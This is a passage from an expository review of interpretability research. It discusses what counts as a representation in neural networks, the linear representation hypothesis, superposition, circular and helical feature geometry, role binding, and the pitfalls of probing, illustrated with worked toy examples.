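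The possibility of error also helps us identify what a state represents. The state that responds to dogs and badly lit horses could meet all four of Yetman's conditions for "dog or badly lit horse" as easily as for "dog". We can prefer "dog" only if we count the response to the horse as a mistake. Yetman would probably answer that his conditions are for deciding whether a state represents, and that he deliberately stays neutral about what language models represent. That seems fair, but most claims in interpretability name a content, such as truth or honesty, so supporting them requires showing both that a state represents something and what it represents.

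The disagreement over tasks is smaller. A researcher can run Harding's tests on many tasks and report that a state represents truth in all of them. Yetman has to say which behaviours count as "related to z" and which changes in circumstances they must persist through, and this brings back much of the relativity he wanted to avoid. His version gives the more useful explanation when it is true, but takes more evidence to establish.

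### Must the system be able to notice its own mistakes?

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, set the most demanding standard. They agree that a representation must be capable of error, but they also require that the system itself be able to discover the error. A person who takes a rope for a snake, for example, expects it to move and perhaps bite, and can realise that it is not a snake when it does neither. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object to letting an outside observer decide what counts as a representation. They reject the view, common to many theories, that a state represents whatever evolution or training selected it to indicate, because they think this history lies outside the system and so cannot affect anything the system does now.

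They build a small simulated network that works this way for salt and sugar. A "salt" unit becomes active when the network receives "looking" and "white" together. If "tasting" then arrives without "salt", error units become active and inhibit the "salt" unit. By contrast, they argue that a feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, has no representations. Suppose such a network has learned to recognise old faces by their wrinkles, and it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. It has correctly detected wrinkles, and nothing inside it could reveal that the classification was wrong.

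This standard captures something important about human perception, but it is very restrictive. It implies that if a frog snaps at moving dots on a screen and can never find out that they aren't flies, nothing in its brain represents flies. The standard's consequences for language models are also unclear. A transformer computes each token in a single forward pass, but it then reads what it has written and can correct it. Whether that counts as detecting an error in an internal state depends on how the correction comes about.

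### Pragmatists and sceptics

Other philosophers doubt that we need such demanding conditions. Harding says her own approach may be a kind of "representational pragmatism", a view she credits to Cao. On this view, a state is a representation if researchers can reliably identify it with a probe and can manipulate it to do what a representation of that kind ought to do. Yetman quotes Cao's requirement that the manipulation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Barez and colleagues take a similar view when they define a feature as something both predictive and causally relevant.

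Pragmatists also accept that the word "representation" has several legitimate uses. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, lists at least four, from thoughts that a person can introspect to any scheme that maps contents onto physical configurations. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is a realist about the physical states that do the representing but a pragmatist about their content. Applied to a neural network, her view would make the activations real parts of the mechanism, while "truth" would be a description of them that researchers adopt because it serves their explanation.

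Pragmatism suits working researchers because they already know how to measure both of its criteria. Its weakness is that a state's status as a representation can depend on the tools available. If a better probe finds a state next year, it would be odd to say that the state only then became a representation. A pragmatist can reply that the state was there all along and that researchers only then had grounds to call it a representation, but that makes pragmatism a view about evidence as much as about representation.

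Sceptics ask what the word "representation" adds to talk of information and causes. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya give the example of a row of dominoes. The second tile's fall carries information about the first tile's fall and causes the third tile to fall. We could say that the second tile represents the first to the third, but we can explain everything that happens without saying so. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complains that cognitive science is coming to call anything causally relevant a representation, which he considers "utterly vacuous".

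The way researchers use the term "representation" gives the sceptics some support. Brain Inspired's *Clarifying the fuzzy concept of representation in neuroscience and beyond* reports that Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed people across the cognitive sciences and concluded that they use the term in a confused and unclear way. The two later argued that this variation might be acceptable and could even help disciplines communicate. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson (2025) argues against trying to establish that neural representations exist by appealing to observation and manipulation instead of theory.

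Yetman replies to the sceptics that representations can unify explanations. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. A purely physical explanation would be different each time, but "it represents where the feeder is" covers all of them. He makes a similar argument about Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests on ordinary games. Yetman infers that the model was not looking up memorised sequences.

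The Othello result is good evidence against memorisation, but a sceptic could accept that the model computes something general and still prefer to describe it in terms of information and causes. The argument from unification is more persuasive. The sceptics are right about the two-unit fact checker, because once we know that a positive first coordinate makes it print TRUE, adding that the coordinate represents truth explains nothing further. In a large model, however, calling a direction a representation of truth lets us predict what will happen with new topics, languages and interventions. If those predictions hold, the term helps explain the model's behaviour.

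### Four test cases

The definitions agree about ordinary cases, so it helps to compare them on unusual ones.

- *A decodable state that nothing reads.* This is the truth coordinate in the language detector.
- *A state that steers the output but is not normally active.* Give the fact checker a third unit that is zero for every sentence it ever receives, and let the output layer print FALSE whenever that unit exceeds one. A researcher can now make the network call any sentence false.
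- *An encrypted state.* Another network stores truth as +1 or −1, multiplied by a key that is also +1 or −1, and keeps the key in a second coordinate. True sentences produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and false ones produce (−1, 1) or (1, −1). The output layer multiplies the two coordinates to recover the answer.
- *A state triggered by the wrong input.* This is the dog detector that responds to a badly lit horse.

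We reached the verdicts below by applying the definitions ourselves. "Not met" means that the case fails the criteria, which neither Harding nor Yetman presents as strictly necessary.

| Definition | Nothing reads it | Steers, but not normally active | Encrypted | Wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: information | Yes | No | Yes | Represents "dog or badly lit horse" |
| Level 2: usability | Depends on whether truth is relevant to the network's goals | No | Only for a decoder that can apply the key | Misrepresents, if the task is to find dogs |
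| Level 3: use | No | Only if the effect fits a content | Yes | Misrepresents, if it causes a response suited to dogs |
| Pragmatic view | No | No | Once researchers can decode it | Depends on the content that best serves the explanation |
| Yetman | Not met | Not met | Yes, if it supports robust behaviour | Can still represent dogs |
| Harding | Not met | Not met | Yes, if the probes can apply the key | Misrepresents, if correcting it improves the output |
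| Self-detected error | No | No | Only if the network can detect its own errors | Only if the network could discover the mistake |

The steering case shows the difference between having an effect and having content. Baker and colleagues compare two ways of disturbing a frog's response to prey. A stroke might change the response without representing anything, whereas stimulating the right neurons might make the frog hallucinate a worm. Only the hallucination changes the response through its content. The third unit of the fact checker has the effect that a representation of falsehood would have, so someone working at Level 3 might accept it as a representation. It fails every definition that requires a representation to carry information, because its value is always zero.

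Real steering vectors are rarely such pure cases, since activity along them varies across the contrasting prompts they usually come from. A direction may be inactive on one task and active on another. Harding would then give a different verdict for each task, while Yetman would look at the network's behaviour as a whole.

In the encrypted state, the two coordinates together completely determine whether a sentence is true. But when all four activations are equally common, a logistic probe, which is linear, can do no better than give every sentence a 50% chance of being true. Baker and colleagues make the same point about an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting them, so a format can be usable without looking usable to an outsider.

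This case exposes a technical gap in Harding's test. An ablate intervention must make every successful plausible probe less certain. If only linear probes count as plausible, none succeed here, so every intervention trivially meets that condition, including doing nothing. The researcher has to widen the set of plausible probes before the test can be informative. Harding allows this by treating linearity as a default, but the wider set must reflect what the later layers can do, which is part of what the researcher was trying to find out.

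In the case of the badly lit horse, nearly everyone can agree that something in the network represents something. They disagree about whether it misrepresents the horse, which depends on whether its content is "dog" or something broader. Harding's correct intervention can show that treating the horse as a horse would improve the output, but only after the researcher has specified the task and what counts as a good output. To justify that choice rather than stipulate it, we would need a theory of what determines a representation's content.

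## Are features stored as directions, curves or structured combinations?

Linear probes, steering vectors and SAEs all rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

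The idea that features are stored as directions dates back to at least 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". This suggested that a single vector represented the change from male to female. But how often such analogies work depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

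### What the hypothesis claims

The name covers at least three claims:

- *Direction*: each feature has its own line in activation space.
- *Addition*: an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
- *Linear readout*: a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates recovers the strength of a feature.

Golechha and Dao's formula for an activation expresses the addition claim. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the vectors in this sum representation vectors. Linear readout also requires each feature to have a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is close to the feature's strength. In the toy network, truth's representation and probe vectors lay along the same axis, so the example did not show the difference between them.

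If we replace every activation (x, y) in the toy network with (x + y, y) and adjust the output layer to keep the network's answers the same, the two true sentences produce (3, 1) in English and (1, −1) in French, and the two false ones produce (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The difference between the averages of the true and false sentences is still (4, 0). But the old probe weights (1, 0) now give 3 for one true sentence and 1 for the other, because language affects the score. The weights (1, −1) remove the effect of language, giving 2 for both true sentences and −2 for both false ones. So the best vector for steering a feature, here (4, 0), can point 45 degrees away from the best vector for reading it, here (1, −1).

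In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general rule that if a matrix A transforms the activations, it also transforms the steps between them, but its inverse transpose transforms the probes. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that researchers often switch between these claims without noticing. In one study of refusal, for example, researchers added a vector to activations, which makes its length matter, and also removed the component along that vector, which makes only its direction matter. Both interventions worked, and the researchers took both as evidence for a single "refusal direction".

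### Park's theorems about the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove that several versions of the hypothesis are connected at a model's final step. There, the model has turned the context into a vector λ, and it has a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

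λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose the difference between the two word vectors in every male–female pair is a positive multiple of one vector, g. Park and colleagues call this the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis. If λ is the context vector, the log-odds between the two words in a pair are then a positive number times λ·g. So g also works as a linear probe on the context, which is the measurement version of the hypothesis.

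For the intervention version, they look for a vector s that, when added to the context vector λ, changes the next word's gender but not its language. They prove that s must satisfy s·g > 0 and s·f = 0, where f is the vector for changing English to French. Adding s to λ therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of the French "roi" against "king".

These results don't determine the angles between features. Training constrains only the products λ·γ(y), so stretching the word vectors along one direction and shrinking the context vectors to match would change the angles without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues therefore propose measuring angles with a causal inner product, which puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Under this inner product, g and s coincide. But more than one inner product meets this requirement, and they had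 no principle for choosing between them.

Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also cite work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles to each other, so right angles are weaker evidence that a model separates two concepts.

The theory also began with concepts in opposing pairs, but many features, such as being about an animal, have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the theory by giving each such feature its own vector. A category with several members then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

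### Making the claim testable

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent *all* features as directions, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak form, that networks represent *some* features this way, which no counterexample can refute. They propose replacing it with claims about one model, one layer, one precisely defined feature and one dataset. Each claim should also specify whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature is merely readable.

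Whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly depends on how the board is described. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, but those trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's were right 99% of the time. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, much as truth in the encrypted network depended on both a stored value and a key.

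### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition lets the layer store more features than that by allowing their directions to overlap.

The smallest example puts three features in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −½. When only one feature is active, reading all three gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. When two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which still identifies the active pair. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at the same time.

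Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features, of which at most k are active at once, and still allow linear readout. They choose vectors so that no two have a dot product larger than ε/k in size, which keeps the total interference from k active features below ε. Suppose there are a million features, at most five are active at once, each with strength 1, and the interference must stay below one half. The dot products must then stay below 0.1, and about 5,500 dimensions are enough by their formula. With up to ten active features, the limit falls to 0.05 and the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions.

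In general, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for a linear decoder, and Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of vectors can do much better. Classical results show that k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder can be non-linear. A network could therefore store features as a sum but in too few dimensions for any linear probe to read them.

The k² comes from requiring a guarantee for every possible combination of features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that k log m dimensions are enough if randomly chosen vectors only have to probably work for any given combination. In the same example, with a 1% chance of failure, about 765 dimensions suffice for five active features and about 1,530 for ten. The vectors in trained networks aren't chosen at random, so these figures show what is possible, not what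 a particular model does. Vompa also notes that the encoder of a standard SAE is essentially a linear readout, so an SAE could miss features that a model packs more tightly and decodes in several steps.

### Circles, helices and magnitudes

The best-known evidence against one-dimensional features comes from Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

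To see what a circle makes possible, number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day k at an angle of 2πk/7, so that neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart:

day k → (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97). Moving n days ahead adds θ = 2πn/7 to the angle, which is a rotation:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

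For example, adding four days to Saturday means rotating by θ of about 205.7 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The rotation takes Saturday's point, (−0.22, −0.97), to Wednesday's, (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

No single steering vector could move every day of the week to the next one. If adding a vector v did this, adding it seven times would return to the starting day, so 7v, and therefore v, would have to be zero. This holds in any number of dimensions.

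The circle still allows linear readout. The dot product with Saturday's position is 1 for Saturday, 0.62 for Friday and Sunday, and lower for the other days, so a linear probe can pick out Saturday. The circle therefore contradicts the direction claim but not the readout claim. Yao and colleagues consider it compatible with linearity, because a linear feature can occupy a plane instead of a line.

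Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represented numbers as helices during two-digit addition. A helix combines a circle with a line. If the circle had a period of ten, for example, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 would have the same angle but different heights, so the angle would give the last digit and the height would give the approximate size.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a less linear code in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store what they have read in a single vector. These networks encoded positions by magnitude, in concentric layers like those of an onion. A hypothetical code with one number illustrates the principle. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply the first symbol in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes

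1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91.

To decode 0.91, we start with its sign, which is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, which is negative, so the second is B. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, which is positive, so the third is A. A linear probe cannot read the second symbol, because sequences starting with AA, AB, BA and BB have values near 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, and no single threshold separates those with A in second place from those with B. The code satisfies the addition claim because it is a sum of scaled symbols, but it does not give each position its own direction or a linear readout.

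### Could circles come from compression?

The circles may not be evidence of a special kind of feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) produced a circle of months in a network whose task did not require calculating with dates. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, then trained an autoencoder to compress each record into a smaller vector and reconstruct it. Each month was a word marked present or absent, with its own direction in the smaller space. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve directions formed a circle in calendar order.

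The circle comes from how often months appear together in the text. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and a network with limited space can give months that occur together similar directions. Interference then becomes useful. When a text mentions "December", the overlap between its direction and that of "Christmas" also raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct. Prieto and colleagues found the same effect for "Beatles", with other words in the text improving its reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained it. A linear decoder could still recover the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect).

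When Prieto and colleagues gave their autoencoders more dimensions, the directions representing the months moved towards right angles to each other and no longer formed a circle. This supports their explanation that the circle was an efficient way to pack twelve one-dimensional features, rather than a single feature with a circular shape.

They make an exception for what they call value-coding features, which represent a continuous quantity that the network needs for its computation, such as a map coordinate or the sine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to do modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, and another to give the relative positions of the 1,000 largest US cities. The first network developed circles and the second a map. Correlations between inputs couldn't explain these shapes, because each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once in the data.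 Both networks also needed the value-coding directions to do their tasks. When the researchers kept only those directions in the addition network's embeddings, accuracy was still 94%, and when they removed only those directions, it fell to 3%. For the map network, the figures were 93% and 22%.

Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two explanations by checking whether the shape matches how often features occur together. This test can't settle the case of weekdays in language models, because the names of neighbouring days may well appear together in text, and a circle would also help a model answer questions about dates. Both explanations could be right, since compression could first put the days in a circle that later layers then learn to use. A circle makes rotation possible, but that doesn't show that a model such as Llama rotates anything when it answers a question about dates.

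### Binding words to roles

Circles and helices concern the values of a single feature. Sentences raise a different problem, because a model must also represent how the parts fit together. If an activation were only a sum of word vectors, then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same:

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks use tensor product representations, an older idea from cognitive science. Each item, or filler, is first bound to a role by the tensor product, written ⊗, which multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. The network then adds up the results:

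dog ⊗ subject + bites ⊗ verb + man ⊗ object.

Let dog be (1, 0), man be (0, 1), subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). The term for "bites" is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. A plain sum of the two nouns gives (1, 1) either way. Binding gives two different grids of numbers, with a column for each role:

| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog bites man" | (1, 0) = dog | (0, 1) = man |
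| "Man bites dog" | (0, 1) = man | (1, 0) = dog |

Multiplying a grid by the subject vector recovers the subject. This operation, called unbinding, is linear and works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The one-number magnitude code is also a bound sum, with the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as its roles. Those roles all lie on one line, so a linear probe can't unbind them.

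A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could handle word order by treating "dog as subject" and "dog as object" as separate features. Zhang and McCoy reply that this requires a huge number of features and doesn't explain how they are related. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, there would be a million features, whereas binding can construct them all from 50,020 vectors, one for each word and each role. In both accounts, activations are sums of vectors, but binding predicts a systematic relation between those vectors.

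Zhang and McCoy first tested the proposal on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. They trained an encoder to build each network's hidden state from pairs that each bind a number to its position. When they replaced the real hidden states with these constructed ones, the networks gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average. They also derived a linear probe for each position from the encoder, and these probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way. Some GRUs stored numbers in ways that linear probes couldn't fully recover, but the encoder could still reproduce their hidden states well enough.

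For larger models, they used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The encoder explained more than 90% of the variance in models built to represent sentences, and at least 60% in ordinary language models. It also reproduced the results of activation patching in three language models, with correlations above 0.999.

The patching results are less informative than they look, because the encoder could have fitted the data just as well if "dog as subject" and "dog as object" were separate features. It gave each word a vector with 128 dimensions, and there were only 82 words, so it had enough room to give every pair of word and role an unrelated direction. The researchers also chose the roles, and every sentence had the same structure. A better test is whether the encoder can predict combinations it has never seen. Zhang and McCoy report that it did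 so in an exploratory experiment, which is the most direct evidence for binding in their paper.

### Several formats in one network

Each of these proposals may be right about different parts of a model. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect a network to have a single format any more than we expect a language to consist only of names. Some representations in a language model are nominal. For example, the number that a tokenizer assigns to "Tuesday" needn't be meaningfully related to the number for "Wednesday". Others are analogue, meaning that their arrangement mirrors an arrangement in the world, as when neighbouring days have neighbouring vectors.

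Mallory calls a representation "structural" only when the network's operations use the relations, as attention does when it compares vectors by their dot products. By this definition, the autoencoder's circle of months would be analogue, but it would be structural only if some computation used the distances or angles between months. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani likewise want to define formats by their computational role instead of by intuitive comparisons with pictures or sentences, and find that the resulting formats fit the traditional categories poorly.

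Pluralism fits the evidence well, but like the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, it risks being untestable, because no result counts against it if a network can use any format. To make it testable, pluralists have to predict which format each operation in a particular model uses. Researchers also need to limit how complicated a format may be, because causal tests provide little evidence if any non-linear translation of the activations is allowed.

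### Experiments that could separate the proposals

To test whether a model treats weekdays as points on a circle or as seven separate directions, a researcher could rotate its activations within the plane of the circle. If later layers use the angle, a rotation of 2πn/7 should move the model's answer n days ahead from every starting day, including days the researcher didn't use to find the plane. If the circle is only a side effect of storing seven separate features, later layers could read each day without using the angles, so moving the days off the circle and adjusting each day's probe to match should do little harm.

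A researcher could test where the circle came from by training models on text in which months occur together at random but questions about dates still have their usual answers. The circle should disappear if it came from compression and remain if the model needs it for calculation. Widening the layers should have similar effects, given what happened to the months in the autoencoders.

Scaling an activation can change the values decoded from a magnitude code. In the one-number code, doubling 0.91 gives 1.82, and the decoder then reads the second symbol as A instead of B. If a feature instead has its own line, with its two possible values on opposite sides of zero, doubling the activation doesn't change which value a probe reads.

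The decisive evidence for binding would come from new combinations. A researcher could estimate the vector for "dog" from sentences where it is the object, bind it to the subject role, and patch the result into a sentence where something else does the biting. Suppose the model then answers as though a dog did the biting, even though the data used to fit the encoder never included "dog" as a subject. That would be hard to explain if "dog" as subject and "dog" as object were unrelated features.

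## What can be concluded from observing activations?

To test whether a model uses a circular representation of the weekdays, a researcher has to change its activations while it runs. Recording activations and analysing them afterwards takes much less work. Researchers do this with probes, with statistics that show which properties account for most of the variation in a layer, and with measures of how similar two networks' activations are. Because these methods don't change anything in the network, researchers have to assume some connection between patterns in the activations and what the network computes.

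### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Suppose a probe predicts words' parts of speech from a layer's activations with 97% accuracy. The layer may group words by part of speech. Or it may only make each word easy to recognise, and the probe may have memorised during its own training that "table" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

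They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, on text in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real ones. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "table" might be a past-tense verb in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess when it meets a word that was missing from its training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

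| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo arranges words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it left the large MLP's selectivity at 4.1.

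Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Several studies had found that probes predict part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had the same pattern, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use this. A probe reached 96.3% accuracy even on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, so a researcher looking only at accuracy might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about part of speech.

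Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard baseline, but a good control depends on what a probe could exploit in a given task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model was. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

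A probe that can memorise random tags need not have relied on memory for the real ones, so low selectivity casts doubt on a probing result but doesn't refute it. The network may also contribute to success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to get the language model itself to do the tagging, and reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the network contributes nothing to a control task.

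### Why more information is the wrong thing to look for

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that if probing is supposed to measure how much information a layer carries about a property, there is no difference between the layer encoding the property and the probe learning it. As in Harding's first criterion, a probe's loss puts a lower limit on that information. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

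But this measurement turns out to say little about the network. Let S be a sentence, T a property such as the part of speech of its third word, and h(S) the activations that a layer produces for the whole sentence. Computing h(S) from S can't add information about T:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; h(S)).

Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then, in principle, work backwards from the activations to the sentence. That is also a computation, and it can't add information either:

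I(T; h(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

If every sentence produces a unique activation, a layer must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text that went into it, and we know this before training any probe. This assumption is mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, and it applies as easily to an untrained network as to a trained one. If a layer gives several sentences the same activations, it can only have lost information.

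Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, a word's part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Their best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and their best probe on fastText left 0.39, so the context that BERT adds removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. BERT's activations also determine which word is present, so in theory they can't be less informative than fastText's vectors, and the result reflects the limits of the probes and their training data. On the harder task of labelling grammatical relations, such as subject and object, BERT's largest advantage was about 12%, again in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a word's part of speech is seldom ambiguous, which makes it a poor test of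 what a network has learned from context.

They recommend studying ease of extraction instead, though they admit they have no precise definition of it. The encrypted network from the discussion of definitions shows why ease of extraction matters, because the network encoded whether each sentence was true in a form that no linear probe could reliably read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to measure ease of extraction. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits used to describe the probe or to send the first few labels for training it. If a layer arranges words by part of speech, a simple probe and a few examples are enough, so the message is short. Random tags require a long message even if a large probe can memorise them. The measure therefore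 penalises memorisation without requiring researchers to search for a selective probe.

### Simple probes as stand-ins for the next layer

The best defence of simple probes is that the network's later layers, like the probe, have to extract information from the activations. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for these layers, and she sees the literature on choosing probes as a debate about which stand-ins are plausible. The architecture gives some support to linear probes because, apart from a rescaling step, each attention head and each unit in a transformer's next MLP starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. If a linear probe can read a property, the next layer could read it in a single step.

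Hewitt and Liang give an example of how a more powerful probe can go wrong. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", their MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suspect that the MLP found separate signs that the word was a name and that it ended like a plural, then combined them itself. The error would then be evidence about the probe, not about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that complex probes make fewer errors overall. This is a good reason to use them to estimate how much information a representation contains, but it doesn't help to show what the next layer receives.

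Harding explains control tasks in the same way. Researchers who discard probes that can memorise are assuming that the later layers don't read the property by memorisation. This assumption isn't obviously correct. Pimentel and colleagues point out that learning a language involves memorising a great many words, and if MLP layers act as a memory of paired vectors, as has been proposed, later layers would be rather good at memorisation. The stand-in argument also gets weaker as more layers are included, since several layers together can compute things that no linear probe can. Harding suggests considering how the next layer could read the property, rather than how the whole remaining network could, which leaves fewer possibilities to consider.

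A selective linear probe provides good evidence that a property is available to the next layer, but it doesn't show that the next layer uses it. For example, the language detector had a truth coordinate that the next layer didn't read.

### Variance and importance

A probe can decode a property perfectly even when that property accounts for very little of the activity in a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small MLP on 32-bit inputs to compute two outputs: the value of a single bit, and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining 27 bits were noise. The first output is a linear function of the input, while the second is highly non-linear because flipping any one of the four bits flips the answer.

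The network learned both tasks perfectly and gave the right answers on new inputs. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then examined the penultimate layer, where the two features play equivalent roles, since each determines one output and the output layer decodes both linearly. To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature, they used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one about 5%.

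A layer with two units shows how this is possible. Suppose the first unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variance and the hard one 10%, but the sign of each unit always identifies its feature's value. Variance depends on squared distance, so the easy feature's two values need to be only about 3.2 times as far apart as the hard one's to produce a tenfold difference in variance. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along each feature's direction, they could flip the hard output with much smaller pushes than the easy one needed, and without disturbing the easy output.

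The order of learning is part of the explanation. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

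The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. The simplest case is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. A network could use one unit for "X or Y" and another for "X and Y", then subtract the second from the first. It could also use one unit for "X but not Y" and another for "Y but not X", then add them:

| X, Y | Network A: "or", "and" | Network B: "only X", "only Y" | XOR |
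|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

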